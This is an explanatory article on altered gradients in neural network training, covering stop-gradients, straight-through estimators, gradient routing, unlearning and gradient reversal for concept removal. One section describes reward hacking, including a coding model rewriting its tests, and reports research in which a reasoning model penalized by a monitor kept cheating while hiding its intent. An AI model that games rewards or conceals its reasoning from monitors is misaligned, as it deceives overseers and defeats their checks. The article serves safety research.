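# Deliberately altered gradients as a tool for shaping what models learn

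## How training assigns changes to weights, and how that can be altered

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes these weights a little at a time until the network's outputs are close to the ones its developers want. The size and direction of each change come from the gradient of a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Ordinary training updates every weight using the gradient exactly as calculus gives it, but some methods deliberately alter it. They block the gradient at certain points, replace it with another signal, flip its sign, or let it reach only some of the weights. Many of these methods were first developed for practical reasons, such as training networks that contain a step with no useful derivative. AI safety researchers have since used them to influence where in a network a capability forms and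 whether developers can later remove it.

### The forward and the backward pass

The first half of each training step is the forward pass, in which the network takes an example, such as a piece of text, and computes an output layer by layer. The intermediate values are called activations. The loss then measures how far the output is from a target. For a language model, the target is usually the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the loss is high if the model gave that token a low probability.

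The backward pass computes how much the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. This is the weight's partial derivative, and the gradient is the list of these derivatives. Measuring each one separately would take an extra forward pass per weight, which is impractical for a network with billions of weights. Backpropagation computes them all in one sweep using the chain rule. Under this rule, if a weight affects an activation and the activation affects the loss, the weight's effect on the loss is the product of the two effects. The computation starts at the loss and moves back through the layers, reusing at each layer the results from the layer after it. Each weight then moves a small step against its derivative, with the step size set by a factor called the learning rate.

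The smallest network that shows this has two weights in a row, y = w2·(w1·x). Let x = 1, w1 = 2 and w2 = 3. The first weight turns the input into an activation h = 2, and the second turns h into the output y = 6. With a target of 5 and a loss of ½(y − 5)², the loss is 0.5.

The backward pass starts at the output, where the loss rises at a rate of y − 5 = 1 as y rises. Since y is w2 times h, the derivative for w2 is 1 × h = 2, and the signal that passes back to h is 1 × w2 = 3. Since h is w1 times x, the derivative for w1 is 3 × x = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 falls from 2 to 1.7 and w2 from 3 to 2.8. The output is now 4.76 and the loss about 0.03.

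The gradient for w1 passes back through h, so changing the gradient at h changes the update to w1 but not the update to w2.

### Block, replace, reverse, reroute

The basic tool for blocking gradients is the stop-gradient. It returns its input unchanged in the forward pass and has a derivative of zero in the backward pass (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026, *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*). PyTorch users call it "detach", and according to the reference page for *torch.Tensor.detach*, the result will never require a gradient.

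A stop-gradient on h sets the signal for w1 to 0, but the signal for w2 is still 2 because w2 comes after the block. If training continues, w2 drifts down to 2.5 and the output reaches 5, while w1 stays at 2. Blocking an activation therefore freezes the weights before it, but later weights keep learning and can still use whatever the blocked activation contains.

Developers replace a gradient when the true one exists but is useless. Suppose the network rounds h to the nearest whole number before passing it on. A small change in w1 leaves the rounded value at 2, so the true gradient for w1 is 0 and w1 never moves. The developer can keep the rounded value in the forward pass and use the derivative of a smooth stand-in in the backward pass. If the stand-in is unrounded h, that derivative is 1 and w1 again receives a signal of 3. The usual code, set out in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based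 Models* (2025), needs only a stop-gradient. If r is the hard step, s the stand-in and sg the stop-gradient, the program computes r(h) + s(h) − sg(s(h)). The two copies of s cancel in the forward pass, leaving r(h), while the backward pass uses only the derivative of s.

Reversal multiplies the signal by a negative number. With −1 at h, w1 receives −3 and moves to raise the loss, while w2 moves to lower it. This is useful when one part of a network should make another part's task harder. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which a network that extracts features is trained against a second network, which is trained to predict particular information from those features. Flipping the sign of the signal between the two networks is one way to do this.

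Rerouting controls which weights an example can change. A developer might let one kind of text update only w1 and another kind only w2. When the choice of weights depends on the data in this way, the method is called gradient routing.

| Update at learning rate 0.1 | Signal for w1 | Signal for w2 | New w1 and w2 | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 3 | 2 | 1.7 and 2.8 | 4.76 |
| Blocked at h | 0 | 2 | 2.0 and 2.8 | 5.60 |
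| Reversed at h | −3 | 2 | 2.3 and 2.8 | 6.44 |
| Sent to w1 only | 3 | 0 | 1.7 and 3.0 | 5.10 |

Blocking, reversing and rerouting all multiply gradients by chosen numbers, and a set of these multipliers is called a gradient mask. Most masks consist of zeros and ones, but Cloud and colleagues allow any real number, and in one of their procedures the learning rate for chosen weights can be negative on certain tokens. A mask can act on activations or directly on the gradients of weights, and the choice affects which unwanted updates still get through.

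"Gradient masking" also has an older, different meaning in computer security, where it describes a model that, by accident or design, offers no useful gradient to an attacker searching for inputs that fool it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose construction guarantees this effect, and that is the clearer name. Unlike a gradient mask in training, which changes what a model learns, obfuscated gradients change what a tester can find out about it.

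### Updates that descend no loss

A small enough step against the true gradient lowers the loss, unless the gradient is already zero. An altered update may fail to lower the loss however small the step, and it may not be the gradient of any loss.

In a constructed example, weight a follows only the loss L1 = ab, and weight b follows only the loss L2 = −ab. The derivative of L1 with respect to a is b, and the derivative of L2 with respect to b is −a. With a step size of 0.1, each step subtracts 0.1·b from a and adds 0.1·a to b. Starting from (1, 0), the weights move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). They keep circling the origin, and the square of their distance from it grows by 1% at every step. A full turn takes about 63 steps and leaves them about 37% further out than they began.

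No single loss F could have produced this. Its derivative with respect to a would have to be b, and its derivative with respect to b would have to be −a. Differentiating the first with respect to b gives 1, and differentiating the second with respect to a gives −1, but these mixed second derivatives must be equal for any smooth function.

Training has become a game between two players with opposed interests. In the example, the weights drift outward because the steps have finite size. With infinitely small steps, they would circle the origin forever. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) analysed the general form of this game in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*. They saw no reason to expect the players' combined update to be the gradient of a single function, and therefore no reason to expect it to settle.

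A programmer can produce the same motion from what looks like a single loss, a·sg(b) − sg(a)·b. This loss is always zero, so its plot would stay flat during training even as the weights spiralled away. *Smooth markets* (Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) showed that stop-gradients can express any smooth pattern of updates. It also described a system of two weights with one stop-gradient in which training under slight noise settled when both weights had the same learning rate, but became unstable when the second weight's rate was an eighth of the first's. Common optimizers such as Adam routinely adjust each weight's rate, so they could cause this kind of instability without the programmer intending it.

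A fixed mask on a single loss avoids this problem if it acts on the gradients of the weights and contains no negative numbers. With zeros and ones, it is ordinary descent with some weights held still. With other positive multipliers, as Balduzzi and colleagues noted in 2020, the update need not be the gradient of any function, but it still points downhill because its inner product with the true gradient is a sum of squares, each multiplied by a positive number. If the mask varies with the data, one part of the network descends the loss on some examples while another part descends the loss on the rest, which is formally a game again. The two losses will seldom be as directly opposed as ab and −ab, so endless circling is an extreme case. But the general guarantee no longer holds, and whether such training works has to be tested by experiment.

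Theory also favours the altered gradient in some settings. Shen and colleagues studied losses in which a model learns to match a target computed from its own outputs, with a stop-gradient on the target. They proved that, under mild conditions, this training comes to rest exactly where the model equals its own target. Examples include a long-established reinforcement learning method, which moves an estimate of future reward towards the reward just received plus the next estimate, and MeanFlow, which trains image generators that need only a few steps per image. Removing the stop-gradient from MeanFlow gives the true gradient of the loss, but the correct solution is then no longer a resting point, so training leads to the wrong solution.

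### Why a loss is not enough for safety

In the two-weight network, the loss is zero for any pair of weights whose product is 5. Ordinary training in very small steps ends near w1 = 1.76 and w2 = 2.84. With a stop-gradient on h, training ends at w1 = 2 and w2 = 2.5. The loss is zero in both cases, and the weights differ only because the gradient followed a different path.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) reported in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that the internal units of their networks came to represent important features of the task, although nobody had assigned them that role. This is much of the reason backpropagation is so useful, but it also makes safety harder. Cloud and colleagues argue that training on inputs and outputs alone neglects a model's internal mechanisms, and that these determine whether the model contains harmful capabilities and whether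 its goals carry over reliably to new situations. A loss measures a network's outputs and has no term for where or how the network computes them.

Altered gradients have to be judged against other ways of keeping an unwanted capability out of a model. The most direct is data filtering, which removes the unwanted examples before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove material on dual-use biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text and showed no loss of unrelated abilities, but they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

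Filtering depends on accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, so more than half of what it would discard is harmless. Setting it to flag fewer documents would let more of the hazardous text through.

Machine unlearning starts from a model that has already been trained on the data. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the term for methods that take a precisely specified part of the training set to forget and produce a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the rest. The part to forget is called the forget data, and the rest is the retain data. Much work called unlearning meets a weaker standard, which is that the model stops giving the old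 answers to a set of questions.

The difference shows when someone trains the model again. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested several unlearning methods on Yi-6B, an open model that initially scored 78.9% on the forget data. One method reversed the gradient on the forget data and added a term to keep the model close to its original behaviour on the retain data. This lowered accuracy on the forget data to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. A single round of fine-tuning (brief further training) on the forget data brought it back to about 77%. Fine-tuning on retain data or even unrelated text also restored performance, but more slowly.

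Ablation is a cruder method, in which the developer deletes part of a trained network or sets it to zero. The developer has to know which part to remove, and Cloud and colleagues suggest that finding it after training may be very hard. They cite evidence that models can quickly relearn a concept after researchers have pruned the parts that seemed to hold it. If training had confined the capability to a known region, developers would not need to search for it.

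Adapters offer something close to this. An adapter is a small set of new weights that a developer adds to an existing model and trains for one purpose while the original weights stay frozen. LoRA, the most common kind, adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a large weight matrix. As Shilov and colleagues observe, the forward pass uses the whole model and the backward pass updates only the adapter. An adapter is therefore a fixed mask on a single loss, which is the well-behaved case. Removing it restores the original model exactly, including everything it had already learned.

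Reinforcement learning raises a further problem, because the training examples are the model's own actions. In policy-gradient methods, the model tries an action, receives a reward, and shifts its weights in the direction that makes the action more probable, in proportion to the reward. For an action a with reward R, the update is R times the gradient of log π(a), where π(a) is the probability the model gave to a. The reward only scales the update, so training treats an action that exploited a flaw in the scoring the same way as one that earned its reward as the developer intended. Earning reward in training by unintended means is called reward hacking. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests that its program was supposed to pass.

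The obvious remedy for cheating is to remove the reward from any attempt flagged by a monitor, meaning any classifier, rule or model that flags unwanted behaviour during training. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) used a mathematical model to work out when this backfires. A successful cheat earns 1, but cheating always subtracts k, and concealing it subtracts a further c. The monitor catches open cheating with probability p and concealed cheating with the lower probability q. The average return is then 1 − p − k for open cheating and 1 − q − c − k for concealed cheating, so concealment brings a higher return whenever p − q exceeds c.

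That can easily happen. In a hypothetical case where the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating, with k = 0.05 and c = 0.1, open cheating yields 0.05 and concealed cheating yields 0.45. On a task with no honest solution, where giving up yields nothing, giving up beats concealed cheating only if the monitor catches more than 85% of it. On tasks the model is confident it can solve, the same penalty can restore honest work.

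Hochberg also recounts an experiment that had a similar outcome to these theoretical results. Researchers penalized a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, whenever a second model detected cheating. After prolonged training, the reasoning model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent.

Penalizing a capability on certain data can leave it in place and teach the model not to show it there. Turner (2024) gave this danger as the reason for a different approach in *Gradient Routing*, a talk about the method of Cloud and colleagues. Turner's group would let the capability form and try to control where it forms. The loss is unchanged, so there is no penalty for the model to learn to evade, but the model is also still rewarded for cheating. The result depends on whether the cheating collects in the region set aside for it, and on how well the rest of the network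 works without that region.

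## Straight-through estimators for steps that have no gradient

Thresholding and token sampling, like rounding, leave the weights before them with a true gradient of zero. A threshold that outputs 0 or 1 is flat everywhere except at the jump, where the derivative does not exist. In sampling, slightly changing the probabilities nearly always yields the same token for any given random draw.

The remedy already shown for rounding keeps the hard step in the forward pass and gives it a derivative of 1 in the backward pass. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named it the "straight-through estimator" in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. In *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) traced it to the perceptron,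 a learning algorithm of the 1950s, and noted that Athalye and colleagues had used a similar substitute gradient to break defences that hide their gradients.

Suppose a unit outputs y = 1 if its weight w is above 0, and y = 0 otherwise. Let w = −0.2, with a target of 1 and a loss of ½(y − 1)². The output is 0, so the gradient of the loss with respect to y is y − 1 = −1. The threshold's true derivative is 0, so the gradient for w is also 0 and w never moves. The straight-through estimator replaces that derivative with 1, which makes the gradient for w −1. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to −0.1, then to 0, then to 0.1. The output is now 1, the loss is 0 and the updates stop.

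### The bias in the invented gradient

Bengio and colleagues knew that the estimator was biased, meaning that its errors do not average out. They wrote that it has the right sign with one layer of units, but that this is not guaranteed once the signal passes back through more layers. Even with one layer, the sign is right only for small changes in the unit's output, and a threshold unit's output cannot change by a small amount.

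Changing the target in the example to 0.4 shows the difference. The unit's best output is now 0, which gives a loss of 0.08, compared with 0.18 for an output of 1. But the invented gradient raises w by 0.04 whenever the output is 0 and lowers it by 0.06 whenever the output is 1, so w keeps crossing the threshold. The unit outputs 1 on two steps out of five, and its average loss is 0.12, worse than if it had stayed at 0.

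Engineers encounter this oscillation when they train networks with weights or activations rounded to save memory. According to *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026), it can prevent training from converging and is most harmful when each number has very few bits. *Q-MINO* (2026) describes the mismatch between the two passes as particularly severe at two or four bits.

The correct value in the example is the difference between the losses at the two possible outputs, 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.1. The estimator instead uses the slope of the loss at the current output, which is −0.4 or 0.6, as if it were constant across the whole jump. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) proved that for randomly sampled values the straight-through estimator is a first-order approximation of this kind. The paper's alternative, ReinMax, averages the slopes at both ends. Here that average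 is 0.1, the correct value, but *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) points out that ReinMax's estimates vary much more from sample to sample.

A noisy gradient estimate can hurt training more than a biased one. Bengio and colleagues tested several estimators on a network that classified handwritten digits. It had 2,000 hidden units, each with a gate that switched it on or off, and they trained the gates to be open about 10% of the time. Straight-through gradients gave a test error of 1.39%. An unbiased estimator, which applies the policy-gradient rule to each gate, gave 1.89% and needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the gates. The unbiased estimator is noisier because every gate receives only the total loss, whereas backpropagation gives each gate its own signal.

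### When the invented direction lowers the loss

A loss that changes only in jumps on each example can still be smooth when averaged over all possible data. If a unit's input falls between 0.50 and 0.51 on 1% of examples, raising its threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 switches the unit off on that 1%. Raising the threshold half as far switches it off on about half as many. The average loss therefore has a useful gradient, even though backpropagation yields none on any single example.

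Yin and colleagues compared the invented gradient with this averaged one in a network with two layers of weights, threshold units between them and normally distributed inputs. They tried replacing the threshold's derivative with the derivative of each of three functions. The identity's derivative always passes the signal back, the ReLU's passes it only when the unit's input is positive, and the clipped ReLU's passes it only when the input is between 0 and 1.

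For both kinds of ReLU, they proved that the invented gradient never points, on average, against the gradient of the averaged loss. If the steps are small enough and the first layer's weights stay away from zero, the averaged loss falls until training settles at a minimum or a saddle point (a flat point that is not a minimum). The identity's gradient also points broadly downhill, but it does not shrink to zero at some local minima, so training can approach such a minimum and then move away again as the loss rises.

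The choice of estimator made little difference in a small network but a large difference in a deeper one. The table gives the accuracy that Yin and colleagues measured on held-out images after rounding the activations to two or four bits.

| Network and task | Bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 2 | 98.49% | 99.24% | 99.23% |
| VGG-11, small photographs | 2 | 86.58% | 88.69% | 90.92% |
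| ResNet-20, small photographs | 2 | 46.52% | 48.05% | 88.39% |
| ResNet-20, small photographs | 4 | 54.16% | 86.59% | 91.24% |

To check that the identity was destabilizing training, they started from good four-bit ResNet-20 weights, trained with the other two stand-ins, and continued training with the identity. Even at a learning rate of 0.00001, the training loss rose markedly within 20 passes through the data, and training ended at a much worse solution.

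These proofs assume unlimited data. *Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) calculates how many examples are enough for a two-layer network whose weights and activations take only two values. For n-dimensional inputs, on the order of n² examples suffice for the average of the weights over training to converge to the best solution, and on the order of n⁴ for the weights themselves to reach it. With noisy labels, the weights repeatedly reach the optimum and then leave it. In the paper's experiments, the method failed on data that was not normally distributed, but normalizing the data restored much of the method's effectiveness.

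The invented gradient is sometimes the exact gradient of a different loss. In *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, Ying (2026) proved this for a sufficiently wide two-layer classifier that starts with its trainable weights at zero and uses the identity as its straight-through estimator. The classifier's updates are gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss that is zero on correctly classified examples. This let Ying prove that, with n training examples and about n² steps, the expected excess in that loss on new data is at most proportional to 1/√n. The guarantee covers a very simple network that makes the same predictions as a single linear classifier.

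### Forcing a network into a readable form

The estimator is relevant to safety because some structures that would make a network easier to inspect involve hard choices. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, restricted a language model's activations to combinations of learned vectors called codes. Each chosen point in the model has a codebook, typically of 10,000 codes, and the model replaces the activation there with the sum of the few codes most similar to it. Eight codes can carry 91 bits of information, compared with 16,384 bits for an ordinary activation of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each. The backward pass sends gradients only to the selected codes.

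Their first test used sequences of digits generated by an artificial machine with 100 states. Codes identified individual states with an average precision of 97.1%, against 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing the active codes with those of another state caused the network's predictions to shift towards that state. However, this network could use only one code per codebook at a time, and it produced valid moves between states 63.65% of the time, compared with 96.77% without the constraint. Allowing 128 codes at once raised the rate to 95.82%, but left far more active codes to interpret.

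Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 410 million weights on Wikipedia articles, adding codebooks that used eight codes at a time in each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). The model predicted the next token correctly 46.68% of the time, compared with 50.52% without codebooks. The lower figure is about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million weights. Activating codes associated with football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. The codebooks roughly halved the speed of text generation, even with a fast search algorithm.

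Many codes went unused in the digit experiment, where between 11 and 3,071 of the 10,000 codes in each codebook were ever active on the evaluation data. The training rule partly explains this, because it updates only the codes that the network selects, and an unselected code can return only if the activations move towards it. Starting with fewer codes reduced accuracy, so the spare codes may have helped during training. Some active codes followed no pattern that the researchers could identify.

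A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that developers use to inspect a language model without changing it. It learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) gave each feature its own threshold. A JumpReLU unit outputs a feature's value if it is above the threshold and zero otherwise. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty for each active feature.

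The thresholds receive no true gradient from this loss, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues defined a substitute that is nonzero only when a feature's value falls within a narrow window around its threshold. They proved that averaging this substitute over a batch estimates the true gradient of the averaged loss. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few examples fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide.

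JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, at least as faithfully as two leading alternatives with the same number of active features. Human raters found the JumpReLU features about as interpretable as those of the alternatives. Few were dead, defined as active on fewer than one token in ten million. The JumpReLU autoencoders had more features active on over 10% of tokens than one of the alternatives did. These features tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

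Learned binary masks could in principle help locate a capability. A developer would freeze a trained network, attach a gate to each unit, and train the gates to preserve one ability with as few open as possible. Bengio and colleagues used an early form of such gates in a digit classifier, but theirs opened or closed separately for each input and were meant to save computation. The straight-through signal reached closed gates too, so a gate could reopen, but a unit learned nothing from an input that closed its gate. The experiment measured classification error and did not examine whether units that switched on together shared a function.

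Even a successful mask would show only that the open units are enough for the ability on the data tested. The closed units might also be enough, so deleting the open ones might not remove the ability.

### Sending a reward through sampled text

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model writes a text and a reward model scores it, but no gradient can pass from the score back through the sampling of tokens to the model's weights. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) replaced policy gradients with backpropagation through the sampling step.

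The method relies on the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth version of random sampling. A language model gives each possible token a score. Adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and picking the token with the highest total is equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities. The Gumbel-softmax instead turns these totals into a weighted mixture of tokens. If two tokens have totals of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, and 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the mixture approaches a single token. For fixed noise, the weights change smoothly with the scores, so a gradient can pass through.

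The better-performing version of GRADE adds a straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the single token with the highest total, and the backward pass uses the derivative of the mixture. The reward model must share the language model's vocabulary and be differentiable, so a reward from running a program's tests, for example, would not work.

Nel trained a LoRA adapter on Qwen3-4B, an open language model, to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. After 250 training steps, GRADE with the straight-through estimator reached an average reward of 0.763 on test prompts. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, reached 0.617, and PPO, a widely used variant that limits the size of each update, reached 0.510. Without the straight-through estimator, GRADE reached 0.590 and its gradients sometimes became extremely large.

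Nel reports gradient variance more than 14 times lower than with REINFORCE. The underlying figures, 0.003 and 0.050, are standard deviations, so the variance was lower by a factor of roughly 200 or more. Nel reports no repeat runs, so how much the rewards would differ with another random seed is unknown.

Backpropagating through the reward model could also make flaws in the reward easier to exploit. A policy gradient reinforces high-scoring texts that the model happens to write, while backpropagation also shows which changes to each token would raise the score, whether or not they make the review more positive. GRADE's model moved furthest from the original during training, while the REINFORCE model barely moved. Exploitation could explain this difference, but so could more effective learning.

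Nel did not test which it was. The same reward model supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so a text it wrongly scored as positive would count as a success. Human readers or a separately trained classifier could have judged whether the reviews were really positive and still fluent.

The reward still determines what a model learns from GRADE, just as the task determined what the codebooks contained. The straight-through estimator makes it possible to train a network with a hard constraint, but it doesn't determine what the network learns within that constraint. Tamkin and colleagues found codes for football because such codes helped to predict Wikipedia articles, and a codebook model trained on hazardous text could form codes for hazardous topics in the same way.

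## Early cases where altered gradients hid a problem

Gradient reversal, unlike a straight-through estimator, is meant to control what a network's features contain. It trains the features so that a classifier cannot predict a chosen attribute from them. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, originally introduced it to build a network that would work on both a labelled image dataset and a second, unlabelled one.

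### Reversing a classifier's gradient

Their network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. A label predictor uses the features to classify the image, and a domain classifier uses them to predict which dataset the image came from. If even a good domain classifier cannot tell the datasets apart, a label predictor trained on the first dataset is more likely to work on the second.

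A gradient reversal layer sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It returns its input unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass, where λ is a positive number. Let Ly be the label loss, Ld the domain loss and μ the learning rate, and let θf, θy and θd be the weights of the extractor, the label predictor and the domain classifier. Each training step makes three updates:

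- θf ← θf − μ(∂Ly/∂θf − λ·∂Ld/∂θf)
- θy ← θy − μ·∂Ly/∂θy
- θd ← θd − μ·∂Ld/∂θd

The label predictor and the domain classifier each descend their own loss. The extractor descends the label loss but climbs the domain loss.

These two aims can conflict. Suppose that for one extractor weight the derivative of the label loss is 0.5 and that of the domain loss is 0.8. With λ = 1, the combined signal is −0.3, so the weight moves in the direction that raises the label loss. With λ = 0.5, the signal is 0.1, and the weight moves in the direction that lowers it. Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 because the domain classifier's signal is noisy early in training.

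In one experiment, the labelled images were handwritten digits and the unlabelled ones were the same kind of digits blended into patches of colour photographs. A network trained only on the plain digits classified 57.5% of the blended ones correctly. Gradient reversal raised this to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on blended digits with their labels. The method failed to adapt a network from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

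Ganin and Lempitsky also observed that adaptation tended to work better when the domain classifier's error was high, and suggested using that error to monitor training. They could check this against accuracy on the second dataset. When the aim is to remove an attribute, a high error is much weaker evidence of success, because the classifier may simply be poor.

### What a fresh classifier recovered

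Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this directly. They trained small networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while using gradient reversal to suppress information about the author's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimates that distinguished African-American English from Standard American English. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

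After 50 passes through the sentiment data, the built-in classifier predicted race with 49.0% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the part of the network that produced the features and trained a new classifier on its output. With the same architecture and data, the new classifier reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the earlier training, it reached 59.7%.

| Task and attribute | Fresh classifier, no reversal | Fresh classifier, after reversal | Task accuracy, before and after |
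|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% and 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% and 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% and 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% and 72.5% |

Gradient reversal removed some information. On the sentiment task, it cut the fresh classifier's advantage over chance in predicting race by more than half, from 14.5 points to 6. For gender, it cut the advantage by only about a sixth. The built-in classifier's accuracy was around 50% in every setting, so it did not reveal this difference.

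Stronger versions of the method did not solve the problem. Using five built-in classifiers lowered the accuracy of recovering race on the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could no longer learn the task. Setting λ to 5 reduced sentiment accuracy to chance. When race was correlated with sentiment in the training data, a fresh classifier recovered race with 60.6% accuracy after standard reversal, and with 63.8% to 69.4% accuracy when the built-in classifier was larger.

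The circling weights a and b described earlier show one way a built-in classifier can fail while the feature still carries the attribute. Suppose the attribute z is 1 or −1 equally often, the feature is a·z, and the classifier's score is b·a·z. The classifier guesses 1 when the score is positive, so it is right whenever ab is positive. If its loss is −ab, reversal with λ = 1 makes a descend the loss ab, which is the earlier game. As the weights circle the origin, ab is positive for half of each turn, so the classifier is right about half the time. But the feature loses the attribute only when a is zero. If training stops at almost any other point, a new classifier can learn the sign of a and be right every time.

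The built-in classifier's lag behind the changing features is unlikely to fully explain the tweet results. If it did, training the classifier alone for a while before reversing its gradient should have helped. Elazar and Goldberg tried this, and also tried resetting the classifier at intervals, but neither improved on their other methods. Overfitting does not explain the gap either, since fresh classifiers also recovered the attributes from the original training data.

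### Adversarial removal since then

Researchers still sometimes treat a built-in classifier's failure as evidence of removal. *FADE* (2025), which presents a method for erasing concepts from image generators, relates classifier accuracy to total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For a balanced attribute, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of ½ plus half this distance. *FADE* concludes that if a classifier does no better than 55%, the distance is at most 0.1, and it treats its own classifier's accuracy of nearly 50% as a sign of effective removal.

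That limit holds only if no classifier could do better. An ordinary trained classifier gives only a minimum for the distance. Leaving aside sampling error, Elazar and Goldberg's 56.0% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.12, whereas the built-in classifier's 49.0% would have suggested almost none.

In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in networks that predict the age of mice from gene activity. During training with gradient reversal, the loss of the built-in classifier rose and then levelled off, as it would if the features no longer revealed the unwanted attributes. But a separate classifier trained afterwards could still recover those attributes from the features. Paul and colleagues also warn that reversing the gradient too strongly may suppress useful information.

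Gradient reversal can still be useful when the goal is a better output. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) trained models on 19,200 synthetic CVs with gender-biased hiring scores, then checked how many of the 100 best candidates by unbiased score also appeared in each model's top 100. With one text encoder, the model found 89.8% of the men in this group and 35.3% of the women. Reversal raised the women's figure to 68.6% and left the men's unchanged. Removing names, pronouns and titles from the text instead of using reversal gave a smaller gap, with 79.6% of the men and 66.7% of the women. These figures measure the fairness of the rankings, but they did not report how well a fresh classifier could predict gender from the features after reversal.

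Some newer methods drop the built-in classifier and penalize a statistical measure of dependence between the features and the attribute. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) compared their own method of this kind with several earlier ones, including adversarial training. They tested each result with several kinds of classifier and reported the highest accuracy. On features from a fine-tuned language model, that accuracy was 12 to 14 points above chance on three datasets for the best earlier method, and close to chance for their own.

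In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) combined a similar penalty with a second network that rebuilds the original features from the erased ones and the attribute. On short biographies, newly trained classifiers predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance on that data, and profession with about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, profession accuracy was about 56% and 61% for the two versions of Akbari and colleagues' method.

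Simai and colleagues proved that their approach removes the attribute completely and preserves everything else if the rebuilding is perfect, the erased features are fully independent of the attribute, and the information to be kept is unrelated to the attribute. Real training on a limited sample may not meet these conditions. The method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) also guarantees perfect erasure only if the features take finitely many values and their distribution is known.

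### Defences that only blocked the test

Image classifiers had a similar problem. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Testers usually search for these images by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If the search fails, the classifier may be robust, or its gradient may be useless for searching.

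Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Each had been presented as robust even against someone with full access to the model, but without mathematical proof. Seven of the nine depended on obfuscated gradients. Under better tests, six of the seven failed completely, with accuracies between 0% and 9% when tested without any additional protective training. The seventh failed partially, with an accuracy of 55%.

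The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples so that it learned to classify them correctly. Their accuracies of 47% and 15% were lower than many of the seven had seemed to offer, but Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for these two.

Obfuscation can also be accidental. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports gradients of exactly zero in trained networks that classify marks on ballots. The networks were so confident in their answers that the computer's limited numerical precision rounded the gradients to zero. A tester who did not notice this would have overestimated the networks' robustness.

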